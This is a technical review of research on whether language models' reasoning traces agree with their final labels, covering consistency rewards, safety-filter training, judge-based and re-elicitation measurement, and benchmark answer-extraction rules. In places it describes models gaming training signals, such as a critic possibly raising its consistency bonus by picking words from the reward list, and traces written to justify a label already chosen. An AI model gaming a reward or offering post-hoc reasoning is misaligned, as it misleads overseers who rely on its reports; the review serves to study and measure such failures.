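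I expect the effect to be weaker in classification. The training problems had whole-number answers, and a flawed argument is much less likely to produce the right number than the right label out of two. A two-label task therefore has a higher β, which narrows the gap between α and β and weakens the push toward good reasoning.

The theorem is also about whether traces are correct, not whether they agree with their answers. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while α stays at 0.9, the share of responses with a correct trace and a wrong answer rises from 5% to 8%. Wen and colleagues expect α to rise during training too, which would offset this increase. Still, a model's reasoning can improve while this kind of mismatch becomes more common, so their results and those of Huang and colleagues may both be right.

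### Rewards for agreement

Several groups have added a consistency reward, a bonus for responses whose reasoning and label agree. Training can remove a mismatch by changing either the label or the reasoning. If the reasoning was right, only changing the label corrects the decision. Changing the reasoning instead makes it support the wrong label. Accuracy gives a rough indication of which change occurred.

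In *OS-Oracle*, Wu and colleagues gave the critic a small bonus during training when its reasons agreed with its verdict. They measured agreement mostly by counting words in the reasons. Words such as "relevant" and "valid" counted as support for the action, and words such as "incorrect" and "error" counted against it. If the counts were equal, another model read the reasons and chose a side.

With the bonus, agreement on the 738 test actions rose from 90.51% to 99.59%, so mismatches fell from 70 to 3. Accuracy fell from 66.12% to 65.31%, or six fewer correct verdicts. That loss is probably noise, since the finished critic scores 68.02% in the paper's main results. Still, accuracy should have risen noticeably if the bonus had corrected dozens of wrong verdicts. The critic may have changed its reasons instead, or changed as many verdicts for the worse as for the better. Wu and colleagues also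 measured agreement with the same rule they used to award the bonus, so the critic could have raised its score just by choosing words from the right list.

Huang and colleagues test the trace more directly, with a method they call ACRE. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes a trace and picks an answer.
2. The program shuffles the answer options, shows the model the same trace, and asks it to answer again. Showing a model a finished trace and asking which label follows is called *re-elicitation*.
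3. The response earns the largest bonus if the model picks the same option both times and it is correct. It earns a different amount if only one answer is correct or if both are the same wrong option, and nothing extra if the answers are wrong and different.

Accuracy on MMVU was 65.6% with ACRE and 60.8% with ordinary GRPO, and the average over three video benchmarks was 2.2 points higher with ACRE. So ACRE seems to improve some decisions, perhaps partly because two answers give a better estimate of a trace's quality than one. But the judged agreement between trace and answer on MMVU rose only to 82.8%, about its level before GRPO.

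Huang and colleagues also report how often the model gave the same answer on MMVU after the options were shuffled. The rate was 31.4% after training on worked examples, 49.8% after GRPO and 74.6% with ACRE. By this measure GRPO tightened the link between reasoning and label, although it loosened the link according to the judge. The results probably differ because of how the traces end. A trace that closes with "the answer is (C)" points to a different option once the order changes, so a model that follows it faithfully will fail the test. Some of ACRE's improvement may come from a useful change in wording, with traces naming the option itself instead of its letter.

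GRPO-CARE replaces the KL penalty with a bonus. It keeps a second copy of the model that changes more slowly than the one in training. For each response with a correct answer, it calculates the probability that the copy assigns to that answer, given the question and the trace, and caps it at 0.95 so that extreme confidence adds nothing. A response gets the bonus if its probability reaches roughly the average for the other correct responses in its group. These responses all answer the same question, so differences in probability mostly reflect the traces. But when the video makes the answer obvious, every response may reach the cap, and even one with a contradictory trace can then get the bonus.

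With this method, consistency rose to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. Removing the KL penalty alone had raised accuracy to 51.3% and consistency to 70.0%. The bonus therefore accounts for about 2 points of accuracy and 12 points of consistency, which suggests that it changed the text more than the decisions. In another version, Chen and colleagues had the copy write a new answer from the trace and based the bonus on whether that answer was correct. This version had the highest consistency, 86.4%, but only 49.4% accuracy on the hardest questions. They attribute the lower accuracy to randomness in the rewritten answers.

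The method of Wang and colleagues has no consistency reward, but it assigns credit to the trace and the label separately. If a sound trace about the bus post leads to "not hateful" three times and "hateful" once, the trace can gain probability while the one wrong label loses it. In ordinary GRPO, a response with the wrong label would lower the probability of the sound trace too. With four traces and four answers per trace, a 3-billion-parameter model got 70.58% on a set of school math problems, against 65.13% for GRPO with 16 separate traces, and each training step took less time. The method should help with slips like response C, but it does nothing about a bad trace that the model reliably ignores, since every label that follows the trace still earns the reward.

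Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" in a different sense in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*. They reward a model for giving compatible answers to two equivalent questions about the same picture. The reward does not depend on whether an answer agrees with its own reasoning trace.

### Training a safety filter to act on its reasons

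*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to guardrails, the filters that check what users ask a language model and what it replies. It divides contradictions by their consequences. In *under-enforcement*, the reasoning identifies a harm but the filter labels the text safe, so harmful material gets through. In *over-enforcement*, the reasoning supports allowing the text but the filter labels it unsafe, as when a trace finds the bus post acceptable but ends in "hateful".

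Their measure of consistency combines two scores from a model judge:

S_pec = λ S_pg + (1 − λ) S_de

S_pg, for policy grounding, rates how well the reasoning applies the written policy. S_de, for decision entailment, rates from 1 to 10 how well the decision follows from the reasoning, and an outright contradiction should score no more than 3. The weight λ sets the balance between them in the combined score, S_pec, which can hide a contradiction. With λ at one half, a filter that applied the policy perfectly in its reasoning (S_pg = 10) but then made the opposite decision (S_de = 2) would still score 6. The average S_pec therefore doesn't measure how often the reasoning and decision disagree.

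The training has two stages. In the first, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the policy, a text and the correct label, and writes reasoning that leads to the label. The judge scores each result, the program discards those below a threshold, and the filter is trained to imitate the rest. This gives the filter many examples of decisions that follow from reasons. But because DeepSeek-R1 starts with the correct label, the filter learns from justifications, which may not resemble the reasoning needed to reach a decision.

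The second stage works on the filter's internal activations. The researchers identify attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that matter for writing the reasoning, and others that matter for the decision. They average each set's activations over highly consistent examples. They then penalize the filter when its activations move away from those averages or when the difference between the two sets changes. Another penalty keeps its outputs close to what it learned in the first stage. Because the target averages are fixed, this stage doesn't check whether the label in a given example follows from the reasoning.

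The version with 7 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 81.58 on harmful requests and 81.65 on harmful replies, compared with 69.94 and 68.05 for the model it started from. The full method also reduced under-enforcement and over-enforcement. Most of the improvement in detection came from the first stage, since F1 was still 81.10 and 80.78 without the second. Much of the filter's improvement may therefore simply come from training on correctly labeled examples.

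Filtering training examples for policy grounding, where the reasons apply the policy properly, seems to have helped detection more than filtering for decision entailment, where the label follows from the reasons. F1 fell to 79.90 on requests and 80.09 on replies without the policy-grounding filter, but only to 80.88 and 80.98 without the entailment filter. The larger model already had each label, so most of its reasoning probably supported that label even without filtering.

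They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

| Training | S_pec, requests | S_pec, replies | F1, requests | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.65 | 9.71 | 80.69 | 80.88 |
| ConsisGuard | 9.36 | 9.42 | 81.58 | 81.65 |

The DPO-trained filter got a higher consistency score from the judge than ConsisGuard, but was slightly worse at detection. The differences are small. The paper gives the starting model's S_pec on requests as 8.02 in one table and 8.39 in another, a bigger gap than the one between DPO and ConsisGuard. The researchers warn that the judge's biases may affect the scores, and the full method used such scores to select its training examples. A stronger test, adapted from Cahlik and colleagues, would reverse a step in the filter's reasoning after training and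 check whether the label changes.

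## How often reasoning and label disagree, and how this is measured

Most published figures on mismatches come from a model judge, including ConsisGuard's consistency scores. People can also read traces with the stated label hidden, or a program can show a model a finished trace and ask for the label again. Published rates range from under 1% to over 60%, largely because the studies counted different things.

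### Reading the trace with the label hidden

Readers see the question and the trace without its final answer, and return either a label, t, or "inconclusive". A program then compares t with the model's final label, s. Hiding s matters because a reader who knows the model labeled the bus post "hateful" can find some support for that label in almost any trace that discusses the slur.

Ovalle and colleagues used this method on multiple-choice questions about history, politics and general facts. Their 72 human annotations suggest that it is safer to ask readers which answer a trace supports than whether its reasoning is good. Pairs of annotators agreed 80% of the time on which answer a trace supported, but only 69.7% of the time on whether its reasoning was coherent. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.7 for the supported answer and 0.39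 for coherence.

A trace can also contain an error without contradicting its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 responses that had a correct answer and a mistake somewhere in the trace. In eight, the mistake was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not affect the conclusion. In the remaining two, the argument for the answer failed. One of these asked what happens to a violin's resonance frequency when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. A reader checking only which answer the trace reaches would write "down" and find no mismatch.

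The result can also depend on where the researcher cuts the trace. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to write plausible reasoning for a student's wrong answer. In the problem, a woman buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The student answered that the package held 4. The model set up the right equation and found that the package held 10, but then added an unexplained step, 10 − 6 = 4. The trace ends at 4 if the researcher removes only the final answer, but supports 10 if the researcher removes the last sentence.

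Because people read slowly, Ovalle and colleagues used a model, Llama-4-Scout, to do the same task on 66,615 responses from six open models in six languages. It classified the trace as failing to support the answer in 0.91% of responses at the lowest (Qwen3-32B in English, with its reasoning mode on) and 13.3% at the highest (Qwen2.5-32B in Korean). Rates were higher among wrong answers (3.4% to 28.1%) than among right ones (0.57% to 8.91%).

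They conclude that reasoning and answers disagree at least twice as often in languages with non-Latin scripts. The averages support this, but Ukrainian does not fit the pattern well. Qwen3-32B had a rate of 2.28% in both Spanish and Ukrainian, and Llama-4-Scout's rate was slightly lower in Ukrainian than in Spanish. Korean accounts for much of the gap. Even among correct answers, every model's rate was above 6% in Korean and below 3% in every other language. The judge read all the non-English traces in machine translation, and the check on translation quality covered only 30 Spanish examples. Poor translation from Korean could therefore explain part of the difference.

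The judge also made mistakes that a human reader probably would not. In one published example, the question was where population has grown fastest. In its trace, the model rejected option A, that Africa has the lowest economic growth, and accepted option D, that its growth is steady. It then answered D. The judge classified the trace as supporting A and so counted a consistent response as a mismatch.

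When two annotators agreed on an answer, the judge chose the same one in 15 of 24 cases (62.5%). If it had misread ordinary traces that often, it would have flagged far more than 13% of them. The 24 traces may have been unusually hard, or people may often have chosen "inconclusive" where the judge picked the model's answer, which would mean the judge was missing mismatches. The first explanation would lower the estimate of the true rate and the second would raise it, and 24 cases are too few to decide between them.

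### A judge that sees both the trace and the label

Most large studies give the judge both the reasoning and the stated label and ask whether the reasoning supports the label, with verdicts such as "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear". This method works on any response format and needs only one call per response. But a judge that sees the label may be inclined to read the reasoning as supporting it, and the judge cannot tell whether the model chose the label first and wrote the reasoning to fit it.

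Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used this design on a task that resembles moderation. Five models read a written requirement and a short program and decided whether the program met the requirement. The set contained over 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Two of the three prompts asked for reasons after the verdict. GPT-4o then judged whether each rationale supported its verdict, and was told to ignore whether the verdict was right.

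| Model | Contradictions | Most common direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% rejected the program with a favorable rationale |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% accepted the program with an unfavorable rationale |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73% accepted the program with an unfavorable rationale |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 158 | 72% accepted the program with an unfavorable rationale |

These percentages are shares of the contradictions. The two prompts that asked for reasons produced over 2,800 outputs per model. If the judge examined all of them, about 2% of GPT-4o's outputs and about 5% of Gemini's contained a contradiction.

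The opposite directions don't necessarily show opposite habits, because the models also gave different numbers of each verdict. When it had to give reasons, GPT-4o rejected 45% to 88% of the correct programs, depending on the prompt and the test set, and nearly all the buggy ones. Those error rates imply that close to nine in ten of its verdicts were rejections. Contradictions spread evenly over its verdicts would therefore have been nearly 90% rejections, so the actual figure of 93% shows little extra tendency to contradict itself when rejecting. Gemini accepted fewer than four programs in ten, yet 88% of its contradictions were acceptances, so it was far more likely to contradict itself when accepting a program than when rejecting one.

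Because the verdict came first, Gemini may have approved a program and then found a fault while writing the explanation, too late to change the verdict. GPT-4o may have rejected programs and then described code that worked. In moderation, contradictions like GPT-4o's would remove harmless posts, while contradictions like Gemini's would leave harmful posts up. A single mismatch rate would not distinguish between these errors, and the difference matters to the platform.

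Jin and Chen report no human check of the judge's verdicts. The judge, GPT-4o, also evaluated its own outputs alongside those of other models, so GPT-4o's low rate may partly reflect a bias toward its own style of explanation.

They also examined models' explanations for correctly rejecting buggy programs. On one test set, GPT-4o's explanations described the symptom correctly in 98.2% of cases, usually that the program would give a wrong result, but identified the type of bug in only 59.1%. An explanation that names the wrong line of code still supports a rejection, so it gives a consistency judge no grounds to flag it.

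Verdicts on code can also be tested without reading the explanation. One prompt asked the model to repair any program it rejected. The researchers then ran the original and repaired versions on the same tests and overturned the rejection if both passed and behaved alike. On one set of programs, this reduced the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 88.7% to 40.0%. Moderation verdicts cannot be tested this way because a post cannot be run.

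Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, audited models acting as judges. Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B checked whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, and gave a true-or-false verdict with a critique. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict.

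Critiques supported verdicts more often when the verdict came first, in seven of eight combinations of judge, subject and model under evaluation. The judges could see their verdicts while writing the critiques, unlike the models in Cahlik and colleagues' experiment. A judge can therefore get a high consistency score even if its critiques played no part in its decisions.

The auditor's instructions also affected the result. A critique had to cover every part of the criterion to support a "true" verdict, but only had to identify one part the answer missed to support a "false" one. A critique that was too vague counted as inconsistent. So a brief critique could pass after "false" and fail after "true", even if the model had reasoned equally well in both cases. A moderation audit would have the same imbalance, because one violation is enough to justify removing a post, but approving it requires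 finding no violation under any rule.

### Asking for the label again

Re-elicitation, which Rao and colleagues used to check their chains, replaces the reader's label with a second answer from a model. A program compares that answer with s. Some systems also record the second answer in place of the first.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, use re-elicitation to predict which answers are wrong. TrAC stands for trace-conditioned answer consistency. Their example is the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. The trace divides both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, then adds 2 to get x = 10. The model then returns 8, which it has copied from the middle of the trace. TrAC handles the response as follows:

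1. It keeps the question and the finished trace, and discards the returned answer.
2. It adds a marker that ends the reasoning and the words "The final answer is".
3. The same model writes a short answer, always choosing the most probable token. Here it writes 10.
4. A program compares the two answers. It also records how probable the tokens of the new answer were, and how the model's uncertainty changed over the original response.
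5. A small statistical model, trained on responses already marked right or wrong, combines these measurements into a score.

In the example, which uses made-up scores, the response that returned 8 gets 0.08, and an identical trace that returned 10 gets 0.94.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on five sets of math problems with six models. The original and re-elicited answers agreed for 87.6% of correct responses and 24.7% of wrong ones. TrAC's AUC, here the chance that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.894. A common alternative, which generates eight full responses and measures how many agree, had an AUC of 0.878 and took more than twice as long. That alternative cannot rank cases where all eight responses give the same answer. There were 7,485 such cases, 243 of them with wrong answers, and re-elicitation still separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.839.

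The results don't establish that about 75% of wrong answers contradicted their traces. A trace may never have settled on an answer, so a second attempt can easily produce a different one. The program may also fail to parse the new answer. Random sampling explains little of the disagreement. When Qwen3-8B chose the most probable token both times on about 295 competition problems, its two answers agreed only 77.1% of the time. The two prompts differ slightly just before the answer, which was apparently enough to change the answer in many responses.

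The second answer also does not come from the trace alone, because the model still sees the question. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the model answer again without the trace. Using only the re-elicited answer and its probabilities, the method had an AUC of 0.734 without the trace and 0.834 with it. With a trace from a different problem, the AUC fell to 0.681. So the right trace adds information, but much of the method's success comes from asking the same question twice. This effect could be larger in moderation, where a model often leans strongly toward one label before it reasons. If a slur alone pushes the model toward "hateful", it may give that label both times, whatever its trace supports.

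### A second reader that corrects the reasoning

Using a different model for the second answer avoids the first model's biases but introduces another problem. Ikram and colleagues wanted realistic examples of students' mistakes for testing tutoring software, so they needed to know whether a flawed trace really leads to the student's wrong answer. They call this property *forward consistency*. A model receives the problem and the flawed trace with the answer hidden, and must continue the student's logic without correcting it. The measure is the share of cases in which it arrives at the student's answer:

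forward consistency = (number of cases where the new answer = the student's wrong answer) / (number of cases)

The test set had 587 examples from a collection of tutoring dialogues.

| Second reader | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 50.6% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
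| Llama 3.2 3B, trained for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the four models, was the worst at following the reasoning because it usually solved the problem correctly instead. Five worked examples in the prompt raised its score only to 25.7%. The small Llama model did best after training on 2,220 examples of flawed reasoning. It is unclear how close it came to the highest possible score, because some traces may not lead to the recorded answer.

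A second reader that corrects the reasoning it reads can both report false mismatches and miss real ones. Suppose the model wrongly reasons in its trace that the slur in the bus post is the writer's own word, and answers "hateful". The reasoning and label agree, but a strong second reader may notice the quotation marks and answer "not hateful", which creates a false mismatch. If the model instead answers "not hateful" after the same reasoning, the mismatch is real, but the second reader gives the same correct label and hides it. Withholding the post would force the reader to rely on the trace, but many traces make little sense without the text they discuss.

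Re-elicitation is therefore most reliable when the trace states its conclusion plainly and the second reader has little to work out. Rao and colleagues' chains met both conditions, since the reader only had to identify the value computed in the last step. Human annotators are also tempted to correct a trace, which is one reason to ask them which label it supports, not which label is right.

### Confidence in the label is a poor warning

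Using the probability that the model gave to its label would take less computation, since the software calculates it anyway. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) describes such a system at a company whose classifier sorts customers' messages into about 250 types of request. A language model checks each prediction by answering 0 or 1, and if its answer has a low probability, the message goes to a person. This works when the answer is the first token the model writes. Letting the model reason first lowered its accuracy, and Tsymbalov reports that combining the reasoning with the probability threshold is not effective.

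This may be because the label's probability, P(s | x, R), depends on the reasoning R as well as the input x. Before any reasoning, the probability reflects how strongly the model favors the label given the input alone. After a trace that ends "so this post violates the policy", the word "hateful" may have a probability close to 1 whether the argument was careful or careless. The probability then mostly measures how naturally the label continues the text, so a threshold on it does little to separate easy posts from hard ones.

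A label that contradicts its trace sometimes has a low probability. In the slips that Li and colleagues found, the correct letter had an average probability of 0.82 at the end of the trace, so the wrong letter the model wrote averaged at most 0.18. A threshold on the label's probability would catch many errors of that kind, but it would miss cases where the model confidently copies the wrong thing. In the equation example, Yu and colleagues point out that 8 may have a high probability because it is already in the trace as a valid intermediate result.

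Their experiments support this. When they measured the probability the model assigned to the original answer after the trace, the AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.756. Having the model write a new answer raised the AUC to 0.834, while using the average probability of all tokens in the response gave 0.672. These scores cover all wrong answers, so they do not show how well each method would detect mismatches alone.

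### Why the published rates cannot be pooled

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, report by far the highest figure, 62%. This is the share of wrong answers (434 of 697) that could not be worked out from the visible reasoning trace. They asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas, and found that every model with a measurable limit lost count below 630. They then retrieved 1,728 reasoning traces and classified all 697 that came with a wrong answer.

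Contradictions are only part of that 62%. Other traces described a method without doing any arithmetic, broke off early, or gave a number before counting and then confirmed it. A trace of that last kind may agree with its answer. Correct answers were also affected. Of 80 correct answers beyond the length at which a model usually failed, 30 came with no actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct.

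The table shows how much the main figures differ in what they count.

| Study | Responses | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues, 2025 | 66,615 multiple-choice answers, six open models | trace supports another answer or none | 0.91–13.3% by model and language |
| Jin and Chen, 2026 | over 2,800 code reviews by GPT-4o | rationale contradicts verdict | about 2% |
| Jin and Chen, 2026 | over 2,800 code reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash | rationale contradicts verdict | about 5% |
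| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | correct math answers, six open models | re-elicited answer differs | 12.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | wrong math answers, six open models | re-elicited answer differs | 75.3% |
| Dai and Fan, 2026 | 697 wrong counts, 117 model configurations | answer not derivable from visible trace | 62% |

Counting unclear reasoning as disagreement can double the measured rate. Jin and Chen's judge labeled 313 of Gemini's rationales contradictory or unclear, but only 147 were contradictions. Counting both would raise Gemini's rate from about 5% to about 11%. The choice hardly matters for GPT-4o, since 61 of its 63 flagged rationales were contradictions. The definition therefore affects comparisons between models as well as the size of the figures. An unclear trace doesn't support any particular label, so it belongs in a separate category from a trace that supports a label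 other than the final one.

Samples made up only of errors also give higher rates. In Ovalle and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-32B had a rate of 13.3% over all its Korean answers, 28.1% among the wrong ones and 8.88% among the right ones. A study of only the errors would have reported about twice the overall rate. It would also have missed about half of the flagged responses, because right answers were more than three times as common as wrong ones.

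Dai and Fan note that certain providers show a summary of the model's reasoning trace and hide the trace itself. A summary might leave out the step where the model changed its mind, which would make a consistent response look contradictory, or it might hide a real contradiction. Either way, a reader can recover only the label that the summary supports. Mismatch rates for these models reflect both the model and the summarizer, so it makes little sense to compare them with rates for open models whose full traces are available.

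The most relevant figure for a content classifier is the 0.4% to 3.6% that Nghiem and colleagues found in toxicity tasks. A platform with a different model, policy or prompt would need to measure its own rate. Most of the models in these studies are no longer current, though Dai and Fan's set includes several from 2026.

### Correcting a low rate for the judge's mistakes

When mismatches are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Two properties of the judge determine how far the rate is off. *Sensitivity* is the share of real mismatches that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of consistent responses that it correctly leaves alone. The share of responses it flags is then

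flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge flags 8% of a platform's responses and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated mismatch rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 35 would be real mismatches, and the judge would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 965 consistent responses, so 60% of its 80 flags would be false alarms.

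The estimate depends heavily on specificity. With the flagged rate at 8% and sensitivity at 0.90, it changes as follows:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.93 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 7.9% |

Sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70, with specificity at 0.95, only raises the estimate from 3.5% to 4.6%. So people checking a judge should read many of the responses it did not flag as well as those it did. Even a fairly large check leaves the true rate uncertain. If people find 200 consistent responses and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.92 to 0.98, and the true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 7%.

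The correction can also produce a negative number, which means the assumed specificity is too low for those responses. Ovalle and colleagues' judge flagged only 0.91% of one model's English answers, so its specificity on them must have been at least 99%, but it could be lower on Korean answers. If translation lowered it to 95%, the judge would wrongly flag about 5% of answers in a language with no mismatches. Comparisons between languages, or between models with different writing styles, therefore need a separate human check for each group.

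Running the judge twice is cheaper than a human check, but agreement between the runs shows only that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. A judge that misreads a certain kind of sentence will probably misread it again. Cox and colleagues ran their judge, GPT-5-mini, twice on 200 of their steered traces, having it assess the premises and the inference separately.

The study's design allowed one check on the judge's accuracy. Every answer in the sample was wrong, and a wrong answer cannot follow from true premises, so the judge must have been wrong about the five traces it classified as sound. It therefore made at least five errors, but this check cannot detect the kind that would matter most for a mismatch rate. If the judge misclassified a false premise as a faulty inference, it would count an ordinary reasoning error as a mismatch, and only someone who read the trace would notice.

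## How extraction rules choose a label, and how they choose wrongly

To compare a trace with the stated label, a script or a reader first has to find that label. In a moderation response, it is usually a word or two at the end of a text that also discusses the other label, so a script that picks up the wrong words records a label that was not the model's final answer.

Suppose a model gives this response to the bus post:

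```
The options are "hateful" and "not hateful". The post contains a
slur, which could make it hateful. But the writer is reporting
someone else's words and objecting to them, and the policy allows
that.
```

Label: **Not hateful**
```

The double asterisks are Markdown markup for bold type. The trace supports "not hateful", which is also the label in the model's output, so recording any other label is an extraction error.

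| Rule | Recorded label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "hateful", ignoring case | hateful | "Not hateful" contains it |
| Search for "hateful" as a whole word | hateful | It is a whole word in "not hateful" |
| First of the two labels in the text | hateful | It comes first in the repeated options |
| Last of the two labels, case must match | hateful | "Not" has a capital, so only "hateful" matches |
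| Last of the two labels, ignoring case | not hateful | The final line comes last |
| Label straight after "Label: " | none | The asterisks are in the way |
| Same, after removing markup and ignoring case | not hateful | The label now follows the marker |

Whole-word matching accepts a match only if it starts and ends at word boundaries, so it doesn't find "safe" inside "unsafe". It still finds "hateful" inside "not hateful", and also inside "non-hateful", because most pattern languages treat a hyphen as a break between words. They treat an underscore as part of a word, so "not_hateful" would work. Labels that don't contain each other, such as "remove" and "keep", are safer, although a trace can still mention both.

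Some scripts first search the whole response for "not hateful" and look for "hateful" only if they don't find it. This gets the example right, but it would also record "not hateful" for a response that repeats both options and then ends with "Label: Hateful".

Accuracy may not reveal an extraction error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, the model labels every post correctly, and each response starts by repeating the options "hateful" and "not hateful". A script that searches only for "hateful" records all 1,000 posts as hateful, and its 10% accuracy makes the error obvious. A script that checks for "not hateful" first records all 1,000 as not hateful. Its accuracy is 90%, but a filter using it would never remove a post.

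### Where the rule looks

A first-match rule extracts the first label in a response. This works when the response gives its label before the reasoning. When the reasoning comes first, the first label is often one that the model is only considering or has copied from the instructions.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight sets of cybersecurity questions with ten models and found a clear case of a rule taking the label from a copied list of options. Asked in which incident attackers had taken control of emergency systems, Primus-Merged, a small model specialized in security, repeated the options before discussing the question. The first-match rule recorded A, the first option in the list, and the response counted as wrong because the answer was B. On that set of questions, the model wrote an explanation or repeated the options instead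 of simply choosing one 950 times out of 1,072, and it scored 48 points below comparable models.

A last-match rule takes the last label in the output, on the assumption that the conclusion comes last. It fails if the model adds an afterthought, such as "Label: Not hateful. If the writer had aimed the slur at someone, the post would be hateful." A fixed-marker rule avoids this by reading only what follows an agreed phrase such as "Label:" or "Final answer:", but it depends on the model writing that phrase exactly once. A final-line rule reads only the last line that contains text.

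Researchers compare such rules by *re-scoring*, which means applying different extractors or scoring rules to the same stored responses. Because the model does not run again, any change in the score comes from the rule.

Berriche and colleagues compared two extraction rules on a task in which models rate the severity of a software flaw by writing a standard code, called a CVSS vector. The prompt asks for the code on the last line. One benchmark's script looks for it only there, while a related benchmark's script takes the last code anywhere in the response. The researchers applied both rules to 1,000 responses from each of ten models. At least one rule found a code in 7,142 responses, and the two rules disagreed on 30.4% of those. The disagreement rate was 0% for GPT-5.4, 52.8% for Qwen3.6 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In one response, Primus-Merged wrote the correct code and then continued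 with unrelated text about a course unit, so the final-line rule found nothing while the other rule found the correct code.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, re-scored 1,319 responses from Qwen3-8B to school math problems.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

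The marker rule missed responses that gave the final value somewhere else. The loosest rule often picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. It uses the last number when none of its phrases match, so it can differ from the last-number rule only when a phrase does match. Those matches left it with a net 472 fewer correct answers than the last-number rule.

Verma does not conclude that the last-number rule is best for all math problems. It probably made the fewest errors here, though, because a misread number is rarely the right one by chance. With two labels, a misreading turns a wrong answer into a right one just as surely as it does the reverse. Let *a* be the share of stated labels that are correct, and let *f* be the share that the extractor flips, whether or not they are correct. Then

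recorded accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

If the extractor flips 10% of labels, a model with 90% accuracy scores 82% and a model with 60% accuracy scores 58%. The better model loses more points, so the two look closer in accuracy than they are. At 50% accuracy, the flips don't change the score.

### When the expected pattern is missing

Many scripts try several patterns in order and stop at the first that works. Berriche and colleagues print one such fallback chain for questions with options A to D:

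1. Look for "Answer:" followed by a letter, first with the marker in bold and then without, starting from the last line and moving up.
2. If that fails, look for a line that contains only one of the four letters.
3. Then look for a line that starts with one of the letters, unless a closing bracket follows it.
4. Then look for any of the four letters standing alone, ignoring case.
5. If nothing matches, return the last line.

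The early steps are sensible, but the later ones accept very weak evidence. As printed, step 3 would read a line that starts with "Because" as answer B, and step 4 would read the article "a" as answer A. Berriche and colleagues used this extractor only for comparison and noted that it cannot distinguish a final answer from a letter the model mentioned while reasoning.

Each added fallback raises the *parse rate*, the share of responses from which the extractor obtains a valid label. A parse rate near 100% may mean that the models followed the format, or that the last fallback finds a label in nearly any response. Fallbacks are especially risky when a response breaks off before its final line, because the extractor then has only the reasoning to search.

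### What counts as the same label

After a script finds some text, it has to match that text to a label. Normalization converts different ways of writing a label into one form. For "**Not hateful**", a script might lowercase the text, remove the asterisks and any closing full stop, and look up the result in a list of accepted forms. The list could also include "non-hateful" and, if the prompt uses number codes, "0".

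Too much normalization can change the answer. Programs that clean text often delete common words, and many standard lists of such words include "not", so "not hateful" can become "hateful". A synonym list can also change the answer if it treats "offensive" as "hateful", since a policy may ban hateful posts and allow merely offensive ones.

Berriche and colleagues discuss questions about which hacking group carried out an attack. Accepting "Fancy Bear" for "APT28" is reasonable because both names refer to the same group, but one benchmark's lenient rule also accepts related groups. It accepted "Transparent Tribe" when the correct answer was "SideCopy" because its table lists the two as related. Of Llama-3.3's 50 answers, 22 were correct under the strict rule and 35 under the lenient one.

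The comparison rule can matter even more than the synonyms. RedSage-Bench, another set in the audit, comes with a script that calculates three scores from the same responses, with none marked as official. Exact match requires the response to be the correct letter and nothing else. Prefix match requires it only to begin with that letter, and the third rule uses patterns to find a letter in the response.

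| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
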